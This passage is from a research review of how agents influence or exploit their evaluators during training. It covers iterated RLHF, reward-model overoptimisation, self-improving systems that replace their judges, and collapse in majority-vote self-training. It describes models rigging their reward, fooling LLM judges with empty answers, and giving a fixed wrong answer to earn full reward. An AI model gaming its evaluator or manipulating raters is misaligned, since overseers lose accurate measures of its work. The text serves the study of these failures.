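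Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the agent's target by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the reward itself. If its target is instead what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires an estimate of something that never happened. It also conflicts with the common safety measure of letting people modify the learning process while the agent is running, because Armstrong and colleagues concede that such a process is almost certainly riggable.

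### The steering term in iterated RLHF

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) attribute failure in RLHF with repeated refits of the reward model to training that ignores the agent's influence on that model. They describe the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The agent leads with its weights, now called θ, which determine its answers. The reward model follows, and refitting gives it the weights φ\*(θ) that best match the labels on those answers.

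The agent's objective *J*(θ, φ) is its average reward minus the usual RLHF penalty. Because the reward model's weights depend on the agent's, the true gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter-steering term}}$$

Standard RLHF algorithms compute only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed.

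A one-dimensional example shows how the omission can matter. Let *y* be the length of the chatbot's answers in hundreds of words, and let their true quality be 4*y* − *y*², which peaks at 4 for 200-word answers. The reward model awards *w* points per hundred words, so it cannot represent a peak. If raters report true quality, each refit sets *w* to (4*y* − *y*²)/*y*, or 4 − *y*.

Leaving the penalty aside, the standard gradient equals *w*, which stays positive until the answers reach 400 words. An agent that follows this gradient in small steps lengthens its answers to 400 words, where true quality drops to 0. The steering term is −*y*, because another hundred words would lower *w* by 1, and that drop would lower the agent's score by *y* points. The two terms sum to 4 − 2*y*, which reaches zero at 200 words, the best length.

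All the labels in this example are correct, and each refit gives the current answers the correct score. But the reward model overrates longer answers and underrates shorter ones, and each refit corrects the score for a new length only after the agent has moved to it. Gauthier and colleagues describe the same dynamic and compare it to performative prediction, where ordinary retraining finds a stable point (here 400 words) that need not be optimal. By *alignment collapse* they mean that training fails to reach the game's equilibrium, so the term also covers cases like this one, where the score falls along with quality.

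To apply the idea to larger models, they turn the steering term into a bonus or deduction for each answer. It depends on how refitting on that answer would change the reward model, and on whether the change would raise the agent's average reward. The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row for every weight in the reward model, which is impractical. Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), therefore uses a simpler correction. For a reward model trained on squared error, it is

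$$-(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla_{\phi}\, r \rVert^2$$

where *r* is the answer's score and *U* its true quality. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain, and the adjustment is larger when a refit would easily change the score.

Developers don't know *U*, so a second version of the correction, called *lookahead*, compares the two most recent reward models. If the latest refit lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction takes off more points. Gauthier and colleagues extend both versions to the pairwise comparisons that RLHF normally uses.

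Their first test of a neural reward model was a simulation in which the agent chose a point in ten dimensions and the researchers knew the true quality of each point. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. FPO's success is unsurprising because it had access to the true quality. Simpler changes also helped standard training. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all past data also brought the agent close to the best point, but enlarging a window of recent data from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help.

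The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but this assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints examined. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction that uses the inverted matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions).

They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 500 rounds. In each round the agent wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the answer with the highest score, after any correction, was used to train both the agent and the reward model. They used Qwen3.5-9B as the judge to compare the resulting agents on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

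| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Lookahead is the version a developer could use, and its advantage is small, with 41 more wins than losses on 817 questions. The reported p-value of 0.029 accounts for chance differences between questions but not between training runs, and all the runs used the same random seed.

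The larger gain is hard to interpret. The "true" preferences were based on the probability that a frozen copy of the agent's starting model assigned to each answer's words. FPO with true preferences used this copy's evaluations of all eight candidates, whereas standard RLHF used only the evaluation of the one it had selected. The correction may therefore have helped largely by keeping the agent close to its starting point. A comparison with the untrained starting model would have tested this, but Gauthier and colleagues report none.

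### Why foresight helps in one model and harms in the other

The child who accounts for its influence picks the parent with the easier goal, while the chatbot that ignores its influence writes answers twice as long as they should be. These results are compatible because the two models make different assumptions about the labels.

Gauthier and colleagues assume that labels reflect a fixed true quality, which the agent cannot alter. Suppose the reward model includes an adjustable constant, and each refit minimises the squared error on the agent's current answers, with no penalty on the weights. The best constant makes the average error zero, so the agent's average score after the refit equals its average label. An agent that maximises its score after the refit therefore maximises its average label, which is true quality under Gauthier and colleagues' assumption. It can move errors from one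 answer to another, but it can't use them to raise its average score.

The child has no such fixed quality to aim at. Whatever the parent says becomes the reward function, so a child that can influence the answer can influence its own goal. RLHF becomes more like this if the agent can change its raters. Suppose the telephone company's customers get used to long answers and start to overrate them by 2 points per hundred words. Their labels are then 6*y* − *y*². With the steering term, the agent stops at 300 words, where the label is 9 and the true quality is 3. Without it, the agent continues to 600 words, where the true quality is −12. Foresight still limits the damage, but it now leads the agent to the answers with the highest ratings rather than the best answers.

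Planning for a person's later ratings can also make things worse. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system has a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if it plans for his later ratings.

The two papers also differ in who calculates the influence and for what purpose. Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how its actions affect the learning process and uses this knowledge to increase its own reward. In FPO, the developer's training code calculates a correction and applies it to the agent's answers, so the language model does not need to know about future refits.

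FPO's correction is also narrower than the full steering term. The full term favours any answer that would raise the agent's rewards after a refit, which Gauthier and colleagues note includes a bonus for making the reward model overestimate. FPO's simplified correction compares each answer's score with its own true quality, and so penalises overestimates. Lookahead has this protection only while the labels reflect true quality. If the agent manipulated raters into favouring an answer, the refit would raise that answer's score, and the correction would add a further bonus.

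### Effort shifts to what the evaluator measures

Honest labels can still leave out part of what matters. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

In Wang and Huang's version, quality has *N* dimensions and the evaluator covers only *K* of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all *N*, with diminishing returns on each. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If a dimension is worth *w* to the developer and the evaluator rewards it at rate *r*, the agent weights it by λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. An uncovered dimension gets only (1 − λ)*w*. Uncovered dimensions therefore lose the largest share of their proper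 weight, and Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into them and generally puts in less.

Suppose politeness and working repairs are equally valuable to the telephone company (*w* = 1 for both), the evaluator rewards only politeness (*r* = 1), and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting effort evenly is ideal and gives a total quality of 1.41. When λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on politeness and total quality drops to 1.34. When λ is 0.9, it spends 99% on politeness and total quality drops to 1.09.

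The proof is sound, but two of the conclusions Wang and Huang draw from the model are not. One is that an evaluator with a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. But a single score can cover many dimensions, because coverage depends on which dimensions affect the score. The developer's objective in their own model is a single number, a weighted sum of all *N* dimensions, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort perfectly.

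They also propose a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the developer's, and state that a covered dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index exceeds 1. But in the politeness example the index is 1, and politeness still gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%. Because the effort budget is fixed, predicting where effort will go requires comparing dimensions.

A second theorem concerns agents that use tools. Each new tool can interact with all the existing ones, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose one pair of tools in five interacts, and the developer can run five checks per tool. Ten tools create 19 dimensions, which 50 checks can cover. A hundred tools create 1,090 dimensions, but the developer can run only 500 checks. A thousand tools create about 100,900 dimensions, and 5,000 checks cover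 only about 5% of them.

This conclusion holds only if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue for this from engineering costs but did not measure it. The count also weights every dimension equally, though many pairs of tools may rarely occur together. They suggest testing the conclusion directly by giving the same model more tools and checking whether quality falls on dimensions nobody evaluates, but they did not run this test.

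Both theorems take the evaluator as given, so they concern reward hacking, not contamination. To address agents that degrade their evaluator, Wang and Huang also assume that effective coverage never rises as the agent becomes more capable. They argue that more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, so a score of fixed size conveys proportionally less about it. They offer no data and call the assumption "plausible but not undeniable".

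The argument holds only if the evaluator stays the same while the agent improves. Developers can upgrade evaluators too, often with the same advances that improved the agent. A more capable agent can also produce work that is easier to check, such as a mathematical proof in a formal language that a program can verify.

Wang and Huang then suppose that an agent can also spend effort on making its work harder to assess. They conjecture that above some level of capability this benefits the agent more than further honest work, and that just above that level a more capable agent may serve the developer worse. They give part of an argument for the threshold but say they have not proved it.

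### A rising score and falling quality with an accurate gate

True quality can also fall even if the agent has no influence on its evaluator and the evaluator makes no mistakes by its own standard. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that propose new versions of an agent and use a *gate*, such as a test suite, to accept or reject each one.

They first prove that if agents can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any such gate, there is a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then works if the gate rejects it and fails if the gate accepts it. Randomising the gate's decisions does not remove the problem.

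A time limit blocks this trick, because the gate tests each candidate for up to the full limit, and a candidate that first simulates the gate runs out of time. If the list of candidates is also finite, the gate can test them all. It then accepts only candidates that improve the *bounded score*, the number of tasks completed within the limit, and it finds such a candidate whenever the list contains one.

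The true score counts every task the agent eventually completes, however long it takes. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions in which each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Tasks done in time | Tasks done after the limit | Tasks failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
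| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly accepts all three updates because each raises the bounded score by 1, but each also lowers the true score by 1. In general, with 2*k* tasks, the bounded score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. None of these versions inspects the gate or adapts to it, and the gate never changes.

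The construction proves that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common, since Moser and colleagues chose the updates by hand. The true score also can't fall below the bounded score, because a task completed in time counts towards both. Once the two scores are equal, as they are at version 3, any further rise in the bounded score must also raise the true score. This limit doesn't apply to a reward model that overrates some answers, because the true score can then be lower than the measured one.

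Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer one. If the longer limit let the slow tasks finish, version 0 would score 6 and version 1 only 5, so the first loss would be visible immediately. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing updates adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

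## Experiments in which the evaluator is updated on the agent's outputs

A fixed evaluator can't pick up an agent's errors, but it also can't learn to reject them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the agent stopped solving problems and gave short, empty answers that a fixed LLM judge kept marking as correct. Updating the evaluator as the agent changes could address this, but it also lets the agent's behaviour influence the evaluator.

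### Iterated RLHF with a fixed labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the telephone company's procedure on a small scale in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their agent was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, which they first trained to follow instructions. They replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the *gold* reward model, and treated its scores as ground truth. The reward models that trained the agent were much smaller, with 70 or 160 million parameters.

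In each round, the agent wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues fitted a new small reward model to these choices, then trained the agent against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they compared the small model's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 unseen instructions.

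The measure of how far the agent had moved was its *KL divergence* from the starting model. To calculate it, divide the probability the agent gives each of its own answers by the probability the starting model gives the same answer, then average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 200 nats, the agent writes answers that the starting model would practically never have produced. The RLHF penalty did little to prevent this because its strength was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the agent's reward by only 0.02 points.

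The first round's reward model had learned only from the original agent's answers, so that round shows how a frozen evaluator performs under this much optimization pressure. Beyond a distance of about 200 nats, the gold score dropped steeply and became negative. When Wolf and colleagues restarted the agent from its original weights in each round, the fourth-round agents kept positive gold scores at the same distance.

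The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores and found a problem that the averages did not show. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high divergence, fastest in the first round.

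They then varied what each round inherits from the rounds before it.

Each new reward model was trained on the newest 1,000 preference comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds. Using all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues attribute this advantage to the size of the dataset, which by the fourth round was four times as large as the others. The sample did only slightly better than the newest data, so old comparisons seem to add little when the total number is the same.

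The runs that trained the reward model on only the newest comparisons give the clearest evidence that updating helps. The fourth-round reward model was trained on no more comparisons than the first-round one, and the agent started from the same weights, yet the gold score no longer collapsed. The difference was that the new comparisons included answers from an agent that had already been exploiting a reward model, and the gold model could give those answers low scores. However, this was the only configuration run with just four seeds.

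Wolf and colleagues trained the agent against the newest reward model, the average score of all the reward models so far, the lowest of their scores, or a single model made by averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score improved results substantially, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of pooling the data. Both require running every old reward model on every answer. Averaging the scores also preserves old mistakes, because the first reward model still contributes a quarter of the score in the fourth round.

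The agent could start each round from its original weights, its latest weights, or weights between those at the start and end of the previous round. Restarting from the original weights was the most robust. Agents that continued from their latest weights overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Agents that restarted from the original weights each time, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved their average gold score every round.

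A better evaluator was therefore not enough to repair a damaged agent, because long training had made the agent's answers less varied and left few differences for the new reward model to score. Starting from an intermediate point produced steady improvement on average but did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised most. Restarting has its own drawback, since each round discards what the agent learned in the last one.

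Restarting the agent also brings the loop closer to the conditions of performative prediction, because earlier reward models have not affected the restarted agent's weights.

The main limit on these results is that the agent could not contaminate the gold model that supplied the labels. The agent influenced which answers the gold model compared, but not which answer it ranked higher in any given pair. Human raters can get used to long answers or change their views, as Bob did when he became a conspiracy theorist, and their fresh labels would then carry the agent's influence into the next reward model. The experiment also couldn't reveal a flaw in the gold model. If the gold model overrated length, longer answers would count as a real improvement. Gauthier and colleagues also assumed a fixed true quality. Both their experiments and those of Wolf and colleagues test whether an evaluator can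 keep relearning a stable standard as the agent's behaviour changes, which is easier than keeping the standard stable.

### Replacing the judge between epochs

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) updates evaluators by editing programs that direct a language model, without training any weights. A *meta-agent* edits these programs to create new versions. Each version contains agents that do tasks, such as writing code or papers, and evaluators that grade the results. The system scores the versions and edits the promising ones further.

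The search proceeds in *epochs*. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the task agents while the system develops challengers to it. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the current evaluator with its challengers on anchor data, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions, and replaces the evaluator only if a challenger scores higher.

Because a candidate evaluator can score well by luck, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the fifth percentile of the values consistent with their results. A candidate that gets 8 of 10 examples right has an estimated accuracy of 53%, and one that gets 80 of 100 right has 73%.

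Iacob and colleagues prove that if each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the anchor data, choosing the evaluator with the highest measured accuracy lowers true accuracy by at most 2η. If η is 3 percentage points, a replacement could be up to 6 points less accurate. The bound covers only accuracy on the anchor data, so an evaluator could get better at judging old papers while getting worse at judging the agent's new ones.

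After each replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues turned this deletion off, the rankings of the versions before and after a replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator hardly affected the search. An old evaluator's errors can evidently persist in stored scores long after it is replaced. The deletion does not remove code, however, so programs that succeeded because of the old evaluator's errors remain available for further editing.

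The strongest results come from programming, where software tests provide ground truth. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the evolved coder, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%. But the evolved coder had a code reviewer in addition to the tests, so these comparisons combine the benefit of adding a reviewer with the benefit of updating it.

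Papers have no equivalent of a software test. Iacob and colleagues used four LLM reviewers, including one that their own system had evolved. The table gives the share of papers each reviewer accepted, and the last column gives the average recalculated without the system's own reviewer.

| Writer | Search cost (tokens) | Sakana reviewer | HyperAgents reviewer | Fixed-evaluator search's reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Average | Average without Red Queen reviewer |
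|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fixed-evaluator search | 42.5M | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% | 25.7% |
| Red Queen, similar cost | 44.6M | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Red Queen, best found | 221.8M | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% | 43.7% |

The evolved writers keep their lead when the system's own reviewer is left out, so the gain does not come only from agreement between one writer and one reviewer. It is still unclear how much better the papers are, because one reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers, another accepted 86%, and no human reviewed any of them.

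Updating the reviewer did address its bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers accepted by an earlier reviewer that had since been replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was 80% accurate on the anchor data and accepted human-written and AI-written papers at similar rates. It was also much stricter than the original decisions, accepting 32% of papers from a set in which half had originally been accepted.

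This correction uses the agent's own outputs as training examples, but nobody measured their quality. A later reviewer earns credit for rejecting any paper in the collection, even a good one. Similar acceptance rates indicate fairness only if the two groups of papers are of similar quality.

### The Red Queen prover without its own grader

Iacob and colleagues also evolved a *prover*, an agent that writes solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. During the search, a set of human-marked proofs served as the anchor for its grader. Three LLM graders then scored the finished provers out of 7. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline designed by human engineers and 3.73 for a prover evolved with a fixed evaluator.

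One of those three graders came from the same system as the evolved prover. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of 114 studies of self-improving AI, point out that without this grader the evolved prover only matches the human-engineered pipeline, scoring 4.03 to the pipeline's 4.08. Iacob and colleagues report the same figures in their own paper. If the three graders counted equally, the system's own grader must have given its prover an average of about 4.9 and the human-engineered pipeline about 4.05.

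The system's own grader may have been right. It agreed with human marks better than the other two graders did on the grading benchmark, so it could have detected improvements that they missed. But the prover may also have learned to exploit that grader's errors. Human marks on the new proofs would help to distinguish these explanations.

The evolved prover's original lead over the pipeline was weak evidence because it was smaller than the averages' standard errors of about 0.4. The pipeline also earned full marks more often, in 55.0% of gradings against 48.3%. Without its own grader, the evolved prover still beat the one from the fixed-evaluator search, which scored 3.60, but its search had used about four times as many tokens. A version found with fewer search tokens scored no better than the fixed-evaluator prover on the full panel.

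Chen and colleagues give a formula for this kind of overlap. Suppose training raises the development judge's bias in the agent's favour by *b*, and the final grader shares a fraction λ of that bias. The measured gain then exceeds the true gain by λ*b* on average, and λ can be above zero even for a judge from another company. If the extra 0.9 points from the system's own grader were entirely bias, and the other two graders shared none of it, a three-grader panel would overstate the prover's score by 0.3, which is the whole difference between 4.33 and 4.03.

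### Building a metric from ten reference items

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, consider tasks that start without a reliable metric. Their system, Double Ratchet, builds one by combining small detectors, each for a particular fault, while the agent revises its own set of skills. The metric has to agree with ten reference items and, more loosely, with a consensus about unlabelled outputs. A second reference set, kept out of the metric's development, serves as an audit.

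The audit matters because a search can match ten items by luck. If each item has a pass or fail label, a metric that assigns labels at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search through 1,000 such metrics has a 62% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on programming, turning questions into database queries, and writing reports. The agent improved 88% to 110% as much with the evolved metric as with ground truth or the best available rubric, a written list of grading criteria. At 88%, if ground truth raised a pass rate from 50% to 60%, the evolved metric would raise it to 58.8%. The reports had no reference answers, so the comparison for that task shows only that the evolved metric was about as useful as another imperfect evaluator.

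Removing the protections based on reference items made the metric collapse into a detector that gave no information about quality, but removing the procedure that manages the detectors over time did not. A likely reason is that a metric can agree with a consensus without being informative, for example by giving every output the same verdict, and only the reference items rule this out.

The protections did not stop the agent from exploiting the report rubric. The internal metric did not detect the problem but an independent judge did, so the system still needed an evaluator outside the loop. Adding one detector fixed the problem. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

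### Revising rubrics and critics

In *DecoEvo*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a frozen rubric becomes a bottleneck on open-ended tasks. Once the agent does well on the listed criteria, the score provides no information about anything the rubric omits. Wang and Huang's example of politeness and repairs illustrates the same problem.

*DecoEvo* revises two sets of written instructions, one for the agent and one for the model that writes the rubric, while both models' weights stay fixed. Deciding which rubric revisions to keep is difficult. If a telephone company kept the rubric that gave its chatbot the highest score, it would reject a new criterion for repairs in favour of another for politeness if the chatbot scored higher on politeness. *DecoEvo* decouples the rubric's evolution from the agent's score so that the agent's success does not count as evidence for the rubric. It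 therefore needs another standard for judging whether a new rubric is better.

*EvoLM* (2026) also trains the rubric writer's weights. Its rubric writer, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 25.7% on RewardBench-2, a benchmark for evaluators. The agent trained alongside it averaged 69.3% on a separate suite of tasks, 3.9% better than agents trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 16% better than those trained with a leading reward model of similar size. The benchmark scores provide an outside check on both the rubric writer and the agent. But they don't isolate the effect of updating the evaluator, because the fixed evaluators came from different models. Isolating that effect would require freezing EvoLM's own rubric writer partway through training.

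An updated evaluator can also give advice. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent with a *critic*, a model that explains in words what went wrong in an attempt. As the agent improves, it makes different mistakes, and a frozen critic's advice becomes less useful. The paper's method, ECHO, therefore trains the two together. The critic writes several diagnoses of one attempt, the agent tries again after reading them, and the critic is rewarded for advice that leads to improvement. The reward gives extra weight to small improvements in attempts that were already good.

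This arrangement protects the critic from some kinds of contamination if the environment measures the improvement. Overrating the agent's work brings the critic no reward unless the agent's next attempt is more successful. Li and colleagues report more stable training and greater success on long tasks in open-world environments. ECHO's results support updating the critic where the environment provides an outcome, such as whether the agent completed its task. They offer less guidance for essays or conversations, where a critic's opinion may be the only measure of improvement.

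### When to update and when to freeze

The best experimental argument for updating the evaluator comes from Wolf and colleagues, who held the number of labels equal and found that comparisons from a more recent agent prevented a collapse that a frozen reward model had allowed. Freezing an evaluator throughout training protects it from the agent's influence, but it also gives the agent all of that time to find the evaluator's weaknesses.

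Freezing the judge does make scores comparable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that when a system changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on one scale, and a rising curve may reflect only the change of judge. Suppose the telephone company's chatbot scores 70 in March and 80 in June, but the company rewrote the judge in May. Testing both judges on anchor data would show which is more accurate, but not whether the chatbot improved. To find that out, the company has to score the March and June answers together with the same judge.

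Such rescoring is more practical when the judge changes only occasionally. If the intervals between changes keep doubling, as the Red Queen system's schedule allows, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 rescorings, compared with about 500,000 if every record were rescored after each evaluation. The judge also stays fixed between changes, which makes it easier to tell whether the agent's score rose because of its own behaviour.

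Developers disagree about how separate the agent and evaluator should be. *VST* (2026) describes a system of agents that search for trading signals. The system keeps its forecasting agents' skills separate from its evaluators' skills. Otherwise, the paper warns, a successful forecaster "could gradually teach the evaluators to agree with its own forecasts". The Red Queen system allows agents and evaluators to share code, and 83% of the accepted edits in its DeepSWE search changed code that both used. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage because one edit can improve both. But an edit can also give both the same blind spot, which the anchor data will expose only if they include a suitable example.

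Anchor data lose some of their value as the agent changes. A fixed collection of human-written papers shows how well a reviewer judges those papers, but the agent may learn to write papers with different faults. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem by having a fixed labeller label the agent's latest answers every round. A deployed product would similarly need a steady supply of new ground truth, such as the telephone company's network logs. Collecting new data costs more than reusing an old dataset, but the new data cover the behaviour that the evaluator currently has to judge.

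A search that repeatedly chooses evaluators by their scores on one anchor set can also favour lucky ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if a search tries 99 proposals, none better than the original, and accepts every new highest score, random error alone will lead it to accept 4.2 on average. The calculation assumes independent errors, which candidates tested on the same examples won't have, but those candidates can still score well by luck. A second set that plays no part in the choice can reveal these lucky scores, which is why both the Red Queen system and Double Ratchet hold some labelled data back.

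Among 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 14 in which the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those reported no fixed external reference for the changes. The counts are uncertain because an AI assistant did much of the classification and people checked only part of it. Without an external reference, a system that grades itself can only use its current judgement to decide whether a new evaluator is better.

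## Experiments in which a model is rewarded by its own judgement

Using one model as both agent and evaluator saves developers the cost of labels, raters and a second model, but the evaluator changes along with the agent unless developers use a frozen copy as the evaluator.

The reward usually takes one of two forms. In *majority-vote training*, the model answers the same problem several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. In *self-judging*, the model judges whether its own answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. Most experiments use mathematics problems so that researchers can check the final answers without showing the model the solutions.

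### How a wrong majority rewards itself

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the model answers 15 60% of the time and 12 the rest. Five samples are 15, 15, 15, 12 and 12. The majority answer is 15, so the three wrong answers each get a reward of 1 and the two right ones get 0. Training algorithms commonly subtract the group's average reward, here 0.6, which gives each wrong answer +0.4 and each right answer −0.6. The update therefore makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely.

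This also makes the next vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. With five samples, 15 wins 68% of votes when its share is 60%, 84% when its share is 70% and 94% when its share is 80%. If this continues until the model always answers 15, every sample will earn the full reward, even though accuracy will have dropped from 40% to zero. If 12 had started with the 60% share, the same process would have raised accuracy to 100%.

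Average accuracy can rise even though the model stops solving some problems. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 60% of its samples on seven problems out of ten, and in 40% on the other three. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give the answer that was most common at the start, accuracy rises to 70%, which is what a majority vote among many samples would have scored before training.

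### Rise and collapse in majority-vote training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with 32 answers to each problem. They trained it separately on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those collections. For each training collection, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. For two of them, the peak matched that of a model trained with the true answers.

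On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with true answers kept improving. At the same time as the fall, the reward suddenly jumped, and Shafayat and colleagues found that the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Always giving the same answer earns the maximum reward because the model's answers always match each other. Solving every problem correctly would earn the same reward, but is much harder to learn.

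In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions. By step 846 it gave 0 as its final answer to every question and earned the full reward of 1. The paper prints two of its responses, one about a sugar solution and one about a moment of inertia. In both, the model still solves the problem in its working but has learned to discard the right answer and give 0 on the final line.

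Freezing the labels prevented the collapse on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem before training, then used its majority answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Some of the fixed labels were wrong, but a model that started answering 0 to everything would lose reward because the labels would not change to match its answers. This is good evidence that the feedback loop contributed to the collapse, which errors in the original model's votes do not fully explain.

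Two other methods let the labels keep changing with the model. Stopping training at the right moment preserved most of the gains, and true answers for 1% of the problems were enough to find that moment. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues could select those problems without true answers, by choosing the ones on which the original model's answers agreed most often.

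Training on the 30 problems of a single competition did not cause a collapse either. The model soon gave the same answer each time it tried a given problem, so all its samples for that problem earned the same reward. Subtracting the average reward then left zero for every sample, and training stopped changing the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large collection keeps training going by supplying problems that the model still answers inconsistently, until giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to raise the reward.

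### What exploration can preserve

Developers often try to prevent collapse with *exploration*, any addition to the training objective that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it has to be. Their simplest model covers one problem with *n* possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength *c* pulls every answer's probability towards 1/*n*. There are three regimes:

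- If *c* is below 1/*n*, one answer ends up dominating.
- If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), the model ends up giving all answers equally often.
- If *c* is between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

For ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. If all answers start equally likely and one gains a small lead δ, the reward increases the lead in proportion to δ/*n*, while exploration reduces it in proportion to *c*δ. These two effects balance at the lower boundary.

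Between the boundaries, acting early matters because an answer's starting share can decide whether it takes over. If *c* is 0.2 and nine of the ten answers are equally likely, the tenth loses its lead if it starts with a 20% share but takes over if it starts with 30%. The boundaries also depend on the reward. Hwang and Hwang put them at 0.36 and 0.77 for majority-vote training with 16 samples, so a developer can't reuse a setting that worked for a different reward.

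Exploration of this kind cannot overturn a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the reward and the exploration term treat all answers alike, the answers keep their order of probability throughout training. For 12 to overtake 15, the two would first have to become equally likely, and the equations allow that only if they were equally likely from the start. Exploration may leave 12 with 30% of the samples instead of none, which lets a separate verifier find it, but 15 will still be the model's most common answer.

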